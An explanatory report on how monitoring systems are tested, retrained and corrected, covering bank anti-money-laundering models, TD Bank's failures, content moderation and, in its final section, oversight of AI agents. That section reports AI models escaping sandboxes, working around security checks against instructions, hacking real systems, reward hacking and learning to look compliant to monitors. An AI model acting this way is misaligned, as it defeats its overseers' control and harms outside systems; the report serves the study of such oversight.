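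This is weak evidence for waiting to retrain, because the underlying model was hardly better than guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so calling every flight late would have given an F1 score of about 0.30, well above any method in the comparison. The more useful result is that when Valli V and Ji rewarded improvements in accuracy instead of F1, the system updated about 169 times and was worse at finding late flights. Accuracy would be an even worse target for a bank, since a monitor that never raised an alert would be correct for about 99.9% of the invented bank's customers.

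For now, the sensible approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule and have someone investigate when an alarm goes off, as the Dutch banks and the British police describe. Neither Dasari nor Valli V and Ji tested this approach on money laundering, where most cases are never labelled, so a bank has little evidence on whether to retrain every quarter or every year.

### Testing a new version

Before retraining the model, the team stores a fixed copy of the training cases, labels and feature definitions so that anyone can later rebuild the model and see what data it was trained on. Without that copy, an analyst who later corrected a label would change the record without anyone noticing.

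The team then divides the customers into one group for fitting the model, one for choosing its settings and one for the final test. The Dutch Banking Association wants all of a customer's records in the same group. Otherwise the model may score too high because it was fitted on other records of the customers it is tested on. Developers must not use the test group until they have made every choice. If they test 20 candidate models on it and keep the best, they have used it to choose a model and need a new test group.

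The final test should use cases more recent than those in the training data, because the bank will apply the model to cases that arise after training. The test cases should still be at least a couple of months old, so that slow investigations have had time to finish. The association suggests dividing the test period into shorter intervals to see whether performance is already falling, and repeating the measurement on many random subsamples to see how much it varies. A two-point gain is weak evidence of improvement if the measured gain varies by five points across subsamples.

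A second test measures how many of the bank's earlier suspicious activity reports (SARs) the candidate model would have caught. The association is right to reject a standard of "no SAR left behind", because a model that had to reproduce every defensive or thinly supported report would have to imitate the old system. The opposing view also has merit, because a lost report is a known case and the gains that are supposed to outweigh it are usually estimated.

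Banks can compare an old and a new model largely by looking at the customers they treat differently. In a shadow run, the new model scores real customers but raises no alerts, while the old model continues to generate them. Suppose each model selects 10,000 of a bank's customers, and 8,000 are the same. Analysts have already reviewed the 2,000 selected only by the old model and found 80 that deserved investigation. They haven't reviewed the 2,000 selected only by the new model, so they review a random 300 and find 30 that deserve investigation. This suggests that about 200 of those 2,000 customers do.

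The candidate model would therefore lose 80 cases and gain about 200. Allowing for sampling error, the net gain is between about 60 and 200, and measuring it took one analyst less than a month. The bank didn't have to estimate how many launderers both models miss, because that number is the same for both. Analysts should review cases without knowing which model picked them.

The association does not consider a parallel run a default requirement, and it wants banks to agree beforehand what evidence will be enough, so that old and new systems don't run side by side for years. That is reasonable when a run means investigating two full sets of alerts. A shadow run with a sample of 300 takes so much less work that a bank would need a good reason to skip it.

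The bank also has to break down the totals by risk. If most of the 80 lost cases involve one kind of laundering, the bank may have to keep an old rule running to catch it or reject the candidate model. The association asks banks to ensure that no single risk accounts for a disproportionate share of the misses. Analysts have to use judgement to assign the lost cases to risks, because the model's explanation of a low score doesn't show what the model missed.

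Customer groups need the same check, because a candidate model might halve needless investigations overall while doubling them for customers who send money abroad to relatives. The association describes comparing each group's share of alerts with its share of customers, and measuring each group's rate of false alarms. To test for some kinds of unfairness, a bank needs data such as ethnic origin, which European privacy law generally forbids it to process. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows banks to process such data where necessary, with safeguards.

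### Approval, release and the way back

People who didn't build the model should then try to find fault with it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) calls this "effective challenge" and asks for reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely.

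The approval has to cover the alert threshold as well as the model. A score of 0.9 from the new version may not mean the same thing as 0.9 from the old one, and keeping the old threshold could produce 7,000 alerts or 15,000. Other models may also depend on the old version. The bank trained its triage model on alerts from the previous monitor, so a different mix of alerts could make the triage model's automatic closures less reliable. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider risks from dependencies among models.

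Releasing the new version to a tenth of customers at first limits the damage from a mistake and lets the bank compare the number of alerts, the precision and the reviewing time with what it expected from the shadow run. The bank should write down in advance what would make it stop the rollout, for instance alerts running 30% above forecast for two weeks.

A bank can return to an earlier version of the model only if that version still works. It has to keep the old version's code, threshold and data feeds, and record which version scored each customer. After a rollback, the bank should rescore the customers the faulty version handled. Dutch banks monitor payments after they have gone through, so they can still catch missed cases this way, though late. The College of Policing also advises police forces to work out beforehand how stopping a tool would affect their other systems.

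A rollback plan works best for failures that are easy to see. Staff will complain within days if a new version raises too many alerts, but if it misses a scheme, they have less work and no reason to complain. The bank would have a chance to notice the missed scheme if it kept the old model running in shadow for a few months after the release and investigated a sample of the customers that only the old model selects.

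### The rules on changing a model

American banks have a good deal of freedom over when and how they retrain monitoring models. SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026, sets no retraining schedule. Under the guidance, a bank should consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model when its performance departs meaningfully from expectations. SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

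The guidance is not enforceable. The OCC, which regulates national banks, confirmed in a bulletin published the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so a bank whose neglected monitor stopped detecting money laundering would have little protection.

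SR 26-2 also excludes deterministic rules, generative AI and agentic AI, which this process depends on. At the invented bank, it would cover the scoring and triage models, but not a fixed alert on large cash deposits or a language-model agent that prepares cases. Banks have to choose suitable controls for the excluded software themselves.

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance applies to other models. The framework creates no new requirements. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts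 or a supplier's modifications. When a bank rents a language model, the supplier can change it without any decision by the bank. It would be prudent to rerun the release tests after each such change, and to get the supplier to announce changes beforehand.

European law is stricter for the systems it covers. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. It is less clear whether this covers a model that stays fixed between yearly refreshes, since a supplier could argue that such a model doesn't "continue to learn". Either way, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, following a written plan.

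Banks' money-laundering monitors are not on the high-risk list, so these articles matter more for welfare agencies. An agency that buys its fraud monitor is not the provider, and the supplier learns about wrongly flagged claimants only if the agency tells it. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

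Medical device regulation allows faster updates without giving up review. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI-based device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application, while any other change goes through the normal process. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

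A bank could do the same internally, and SR 26-2 leaves it free to do so. The validators might approve a year of quarterly refreshes in advance, provided the features and model design stay the same, alerts stay within 15% of the forecast, and the refreshed model misses no more than a set share of the known cases in any risk type. Anything outside those limits, such as a new feature or a changed label definition, would need a full review. This would partly address the industry's complaint that approvals take months.

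The plan should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If each quarterly refresh is allowed to lose up to 2% of known cases, eight refreshes in a row could pass and still leave the bank missing 15% of the cases it used to catch.

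## How detected issues change rules, thresholds and policies

Retraining corrects only some of a monitor's errors. If the written rule is unclear or wrong, analysts' decisions on alerts will reflect the fault, and a model retrained on those decisions will learn it. A bank therefore has to find the cause of an error before deciding what to change.

### Finding the cause of an error

One way to find the cause is to give the case to several trained reviewers without showing them the earlier decision or the model's score. Each reviewer says what the written rule requires and whether that result would be right.

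| What the reviewers conclude | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with each other but not with the recorded disposition | The first reviewer made a mistake | The label |
| They agree with the recorded disposition, but the model scored the case wrongly | The model | The model, by retraining or adding a missing feature |
| They disagree about what the rule requires | The rule is unclear | The wording of the rule |
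| They agree on what the rule requires but think the result is wrong | The rule | The rule itself |

In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's pictures of breast cancer symptoms after failing to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on them. Meta's rules already allowed nudity in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer, so the fault was in the model and the rule needed no change. In January 2021, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended better detection of text in images.

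A single disputed case rarely shows whether a rule needs to change, because reviewers may disagree for reasons unrelated to the rule. One may have overlooked a document, or the file may contain too little information to decide. Suppose the invented bank gives 60 disputed alerts to three analysts each, and the analysts disagree on 12. If the 12 have nothing in common, better files or training might help most. If ten of them depend on whether a transfer from a cousin counts as an explained payment, the rule probably needs a sentence about relatives.

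Three analysts who took the same course may agree on the same misreading of a rule, so it helps to include someone from the team that wrote it. That person can also say whether an odd result was intended. For example, a rule that flags many innocent charities may be a mistake, or the bank may have accepted the extra work because one charity had financed terrorism.

Some errors come from missing data. If a type of payment never reaches the monitor, the monitor can't detect it until somebody connects the data, even if the labels, model or rules change.

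### From a new scheme to a dedicated model

Suppose a branch employee at the invented bank notices that a student's account receives dozens of small transfers a week from strangers and sends almost all the money abroad within a day. An investigator finds four more accounts sending money to the same recipient. The five customers are among the 400 in the earlier example who had adopted a laundering method that raised no alerts.

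The bank first enters the scheme in its formal risk assessment. The entry describes how the scheme appears in an account, how likely it is at this bank and how much harm it could do. It also lists the controls that already apply, none of which catches this scheme. Under the approach the Dutch Banking Association describes, the bank must add a control if the remaining risk is greater than it has agreed to accept. The entry also helps managers decide which work to do first, since the same engineers and analysts have other gaps to fix.

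Five cases are far too few to train a model, but they are enough for a temporary rule. The bank might raise an alert when a personal account receives transfers from at least 30 people in a week and sends on 90% of the money within a day. The team can test the rule on last month's payments before switching it on. If it would have flagged 40,000 customers, the team has to narrow it. If it would have flagged 2,000, five or six analysts could review them in a month.

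The temporary rule also produces labels. Analysts record whether each customer was using this scheme, some other scheme or none, and after a month the bank might have about 250 confirmed cases. It can then train what the association calls a focus model, which looks for a single risk. If the bank had only a few dozen confirmed cases, it could use a semi-supervised method, which learns from a small number of labelled customers and many unlabelled ones.

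The bank also needs cases for the model from outside the rule's alerts, such as police inquiries, branch referrals or a sample of customers who nearly triggered the rule, because none of the alerts would involve a launderer who uses 25 senders.

Some schemes can be detected without a model. The association considers rules suitable for risks that show up in only a few ways, such as basic structuring, if tests confirm that the rules work. It contrasts these risks with VAT carousel fraud, in which chains of companies trade goods and one disappears with the tax. This fraud has many signs, none of which is sufficient alone. For the student accounts, the bank could compare the focus model with the temporary rule in a shadow run and retire the rule if the model finds more. It should also give the rule a review date, because the people who know why it exists may leave.

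### Moving a threshold

The limit of 30 senders was a guess based on five cases. The bank can improve it by sampling customers in bands above and below the limit. In this example, analysts fully investigate 150 customers in each band, all of whom also meet the rule's 90% condition.

| Senders in a week | Customers | Deserving cases among 150 reviewed | Estimated cases in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
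| 40 or more | 900 | 30 (20%) | 180 |
| 30–39 | 1,100 | 9 (6%) | 66 |
| 20–29 | 3,000 | 6 (4%) | 120 |
| 10–19 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the limit to 20 would find about 120 more launderers a month but require 3,000 more reviews, the work of more than eight analysts. Raising it to 40 would free three analysts but miss about 66 more launderers. For either decision, the bank should look at the band it would add or drop rather than the rule's overall precision of about 12%, which averages the two upper bands.

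These estimates come from small samples. The true share in the 20–29 band could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the lowest band could still contain more than 200 launderers, even though none of the 150 customers sampled there was one.

The bank may not need one limit for everybody. If five of the six cases in the 20–29 band involved accounts less than six months old, it could lower the limit to 20 for new accounts only and catch most of those launderers with far fewer reviews. Similarly, a corner shop and a multinational should rarely have the same cash limit.

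How many extra reviews are justified to catch one more launderer is a decision for managers rather than data scientists, because it depends on the harm the scheme does and on what else the analysts could investigate, neither of which can be determined from the sample. The association wants the bank to document its reasons for the chosen threshold, with the supporting analysis, so that auditors and regulators can check them. The record should include both the cases the bank expects to miss and the alerts it expects to avoid.

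After a compliance officer or senior manager approves a new threshold, engineers still have to put it in place, which was a problem at TD Bank.

### Policies that a model reads directly

In some newer monitors, a language model receives the written policy together with each item, such as a post or a case file, and decides whether the item breaks the policy. An edit to the policy takes effect with the next item, without retraining or new code. Researchers call this approach "policy as prompt".

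OpenAI described a way to develop a moderation policy in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023). Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples using only the written policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it, repeating the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this could cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. In its tests, GPT-4 labelled about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

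The process treats the model's disagreement, like a human reviewer's, as a possible sign that a rule is unclear. But the model can also misread a sentence that every trained person understands. Rewriting the policy until the model gets the examples right may then make it confusing for the staff who also have to follow it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge content against whatever policy the user supplies. In OpenAI's test with several policies at once, even the larger model got every policy right on fewer than half of the items. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right 48% of the time. OpenAI also cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so the new models are most useful where a policy is new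 or changes often.

Small changes in wording can matter too. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla et al., 2025) lists sensitivity to a prompt's structure and formatting among the main difficulties with the approach. Moving an exception from the end of a policy to the beginning might change some decisions, even though a lawyer would say the two versions mean the same thing.

A bank that uses a language model to recommend whether to close or escalate alerts has to retest old cases after every edit to the model's policy. Suppose a bank adds a sentence to the policy saying that small transfers between relatives normally need no escalation. It then tests the old and new policies on 500 past cases with well-established answers. The model gets 450 right under the old policy and 460 under the new one.

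A new policy that gets ten more cases right overall may have corrected 30 and introduced errors in 20 others. The team has to read those 20. It might find that the model now closes any alert in which the sender and the customer share a surname, which launderers could easily exploit. The team should also run the old policy twice, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If eight answers differ between those two runs, some of the 50 changes under the new policy are probably due to chance.

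Before the retest, experts have to relabel any cases where the edit deliberately changes the right answer, or the test will count correct decisions as errors. The team also needs to test the policy on cases that nobody looked at while writing it, for the same reason that developers keep a separate test set for a trained model.

Policy as prompt removes much of the delay in changing a rule, but some of that delay was time people spent checking the change. An employee who edits one sentence of the policy can alter thousands of decisions that afternoon. The bank should treat the edit as the release of a new monitor, with a recorded version, an approval and a way to restore the old text.

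### TD Bank and Meta

TD Bank's US business found many of the faults in its monitoring but left them in place for years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2024. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no detection rules, which it called monitoring scenarios, made no substantive changes to the settings of existing ones, and removed at least nine.

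Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's automated system did not check 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value, or about $18.3 trillion. It excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and other types of transaction. Many of these payments carried little risk, so the total greatly overstates the suspicious activity the bank might have missed. But the bank never systematically reviewed whether the exclusions still made sense, and in 2012, 2019 and 2020 executives or middle managers rejected staff proposals to monitor domestic transfers.

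The bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a rule can exist without being useful. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 and in August 2020 added it to two existing wire-transfer scenarios, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer would have had to send over nine-tenths of the monthly limit within five days to trigger the sending alert. In 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank had scenario-based monitoring of Zelle, which was literally true.

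In about 2011, the bank also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust their thresholds and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, a man staff knew as David worked with associates to move about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash.

New rules alone might not have stopped David. Branch staff openly suspected him, and monthly reports to the executive responsible for US compliance highlighted his network's purchases of bank cheques. She did not read them carefully because she wrongly believed other executives also received them. Still, the Department of Justice says hundreds of millions of dollars of suspicious transactions by two laundering networks raised no alerts because the cash scenarios were missing.

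TD had also effectively stopped testing below its thresholds by the start of 2018, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. In February 2018, another American bank, almost certainly U.S. Bank, settled with prosecutors partly because it had stopped the same kind of testing. The TD executive nonetheless assured an oversight committee that her bank did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold.

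Tight budgets explain much of this. Senior executives expected departments to keep their budgets flat, and the bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. Responsibility was also divided. The executive in charge of US compliance needed her superior's approval for her budget and hiring, and she believed that she didn't supervise monitoring technology because the technology team reported to him. The bank also had no written procedure for adding a scenario. The OCC called for one in 2013, staff drafted one in 2017 without finishing it, and the bank's internal auditors reported the same gap in 2020.

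The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports a $1.8 billion resolution. TD Bank Group (2024) announced on 10 October 2024, the day of the plea, that it had also consented to orders from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and FinCEN.

Meta removed posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word was praise. The word is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents and disasters. Reviewers could apply the rule consistently, but it still removed news reports and neutral discussion. According to the Oversight Board, the word accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

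Meta asked the Board for advice in early 2023. In March 2024, the Board recommended ending the blanket ban and removing these posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would follow this approach. The change took well over a year, which is slow for a rule that affected so many posts, but Meta corrected the rule instead of having reviewers or models work around it.

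The difference is partly due to what happens after someone reports a fault. The Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta has agreed to answer the recommendations publicly, usually within 60 days, so the public can see when it refuses one. At TD Bank, a manager could shelve a proposal without explaining why to anyone outside the bank. The comparison has limits, since Meta itself asked for advice about "shaheed" and can publish its rules more easily than a bank can. If a bank disclosed exactly which transfers raise an alert, launderers could more easily avoid them. But it could still report every rejected proposal, with the reason, to its board of directors and its regulator.

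### FinCEN's proposal to judge programmes by effectiveness

American regulators are considering giving banks more freedom over such decisions. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would rewrite the requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes and replace a 2024 proposal. The new rule would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers and activities. A bank might raise a threshold that mostly flags pensioners and use the time saved to investigate shell companies.

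Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take certain enforcement or supervisory actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of those actions. FinCEN says examiners and auditors should not substitute their subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable, risk-based choices.

The case for the change is that banks now spend too much effort on documents and low-risk alerts because they fear criticism from examiners. That fear also discourages improvement. Leaving a poor rule in place is safer for a compliance officer than replacing it, because an officer who replaces it can be blamed for any report the old rule would have produced and the new one would not.

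Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, supports the aim of the proposed rule but objects to parts of its text. It points out that a bank can reduce alerts either by improving its monitoring or by making it less sensitive, and wants the final rule to say that a fall in alerts or reports does not by itself show that a programme is effective. The group is right to make this distinction, because FinCEN's summary describes an effective programme largely through the design of its policies and controls and sets no measure of how much laundering a bank misses.

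Transparency International U.S. is most concerned about the proposal's limit on enforcement. Regulators would generally need a "significant or systemic failure" before acting against a bank with an established programme. The group fears this would protect banks whose programmes look good on paper but fail in practice. It wants the definition of such a failure to include a serious failure in a single high-risk business, and a pattern of smaller failures that together impair monitoring. It also asks that banks update their risk assessments when outside threats change, such as when criminals adopt a new payment technology.

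TD Bank's case partly supports this objection. The Department of Justice wrote that parts of the bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper". By 2024, its failures would surely have counted as systemic, but regulators may not have been able to act under the new standard on the early signs, such as the missing procedure for new scenarios or the delays in particular technology projects. But regulators had more freedom to act throughout those years, and the bank still didn't fix its monitoring. Stronger powers help only if regulators check that promised changes have happened. The bank told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing scenarios for high-risk customers, but it never introduced them.

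The rule is not yet in force. Three other federal regulators made matching proposals in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The law firm still described them all as proposals in late October. At the end of November, Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) also described FinCEN's other reforms that year as proposed. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance*, the programme rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version. Banks are therefore unlikely to have to comply before the end of 2027.

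## When the monitored party is itself an AI system

A company that monitors its own AI system controls both the monitor and the system, so it has more ways to respond to a finding than a bank that detects money laundering. The bank can report the customer or close the account, but it can't directly change how the customer behaves. Suppose a coding agent, asked to fix a bug, opens a file of passwords it has no permission to read. If the monitor missed this, the company can retrain the monitor. It can also retrain the agent to leave such files alone, or move the passwords to where the agent can't reach them. If the task itself was too risky, the company can change its usage policy to require a person to approve similar tasks in advance.

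Taking away access works immediately, whatever the agent has learned, but it protects only those passwords. Retraining the agent might prevent similar behaviour everywhere, though the company then has to show that it did. Showing this is easier than in banking, because the company can put the same model back into the same situation with new safeguards as often as it likes, while a bank can't recreate its customers' past behaviour to test a change.

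### From a flagged action to a person

For conversations, the first check is usually automatic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's released Claude models have classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies in real time and block prohibited activity, such as writing malware. These classifiers protect only the conversations they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering contractor chats that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its filters against biological weapons, until April 2026.

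Agents need more elaborate review because they can do harm over many steps with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and send possible problems to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

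In a bank, by contrast, a customer can usually keep making payments until an analyst reaches the alert. OpenAI has since made stopping more automatic. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, a training run pauses by itself if nobody answers a priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI also had a central control that stops research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Deciding to stop could take much longer, since the two 30-minute targets together allow an hour.

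All this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. People still decide the doubtful cases, and they can wrongly dismiss an alert just as bank analysts can. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but it doesn't report how often reviewers made this mistake.

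### A long-running model at OpenAI

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened during limited internal use of the model.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and then posted the results publicly. In another task, it looked for other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that had stopped it. Earlier models usually gave up when blocked.

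Many existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a problem when each step looked acceptable on its own. A bank rule that checks deposits individually can miss structuring for the same reason. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. It also made the model's actions easier for users to see.

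Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. As of 20 July, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

This was a sensible test, but the published result is weak evidence. OpenAI gives no numbers. It also designed the safeguards in response to the kinds of incident it replayed, so they might do worse against a new kind of failure. OpenAI's severity judgements are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. The lack of detected problems in the following weeks is reassuring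 only if the monitor would have noticed one.

A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation, which became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier training, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI extended that coverage. It also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release.

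The next pause began on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded, through previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

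The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is narrow because it doesn't rule out routes that take some effort. But trying to defeat the safeguards is a stronger test than replaying known incidents, since it can uncover new failures.

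### Hacking tests at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had begun searching for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months and questioned whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

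The July search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later found it in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the search had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

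No bank could afford a comparable search of the customers who triggered no alert. But finding all four known cases is a limited test of recall. If the four were a random sample of such incidents, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that its search finds more than about 47% of them.

After the July discovery, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The main addition was a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes.

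Outside testers now have to verify that the sandbox is closed before each evaluation and state in every prompt what the model may access. They also have to confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of cybersecurity test and most of the training. Some training environments stayed paused until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready. As evidence for resuming, Anthropic reported that it had searched its recent internal evaluations and, in those that used its own sandbox tools, found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes. The August account gives no detection rate for the new classifier, so the argument for resuming depended more on the addition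 of safeguards than on measurements of how well they worked.

Anthropic later reported, based on its measurements, that the new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded there was no real harm. A bank analyst who accepts a customer's explanation without checking it makes a similar mistake.

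It is less clear that Anthropic has corrected the models' behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single root cause and is cautious about applying the simulated results to real systems. If the real rate were 30%, Anthropic would still depend heavily on sandboxes and monitors.

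### Turning a detected failure into a training fix

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It saw this as a sign of reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for various problems and reinstated those environments only once they were fixed.

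To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems; it had misbehaved less before that training. This result supports repairing faulty environments, although Anthropic does not claim that these environments fully explain the July incidents.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an AI system could find training fixes by itself. As Anthropic describes the study, Claude worked separately on ten known kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. For each, it searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained another model, tested it on several public benchmarks, and then tried again. The rules excluded methods that damaged the model's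 general abilities and barred Claude from copying its own alignment directly into the model. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before Claude ran it.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For example, a model that improves from 60 to 94 out of 100 has closed 85% of the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen during its research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

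On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. Claude had an advantage because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early copy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples.

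These results are promising for failures that somebody already knows how to measure. The July incidents were harder because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Somebody had to turn the incidents into a test before any researcher, human or automated, could optimise against it. The study also checked only a limited set of general abilities and did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

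Automated research needs monitoring too. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts from the research agents and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). The researchers are cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but the true number could be higher.

### When training weakens the monitor

A model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to look compliant, which makes the monitor less informative. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor flags 80 of those. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for every alert, and the number of alerts falls to 16.

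| Invented agent, 10,000 tasks | Misbehaves | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Afterwards, if its behaviour improved | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Afterwards, if it mostly learned to look compliant | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The developer sees 16 alerts in either case. To tell the two apart, it needs evidence that played no part in the training.

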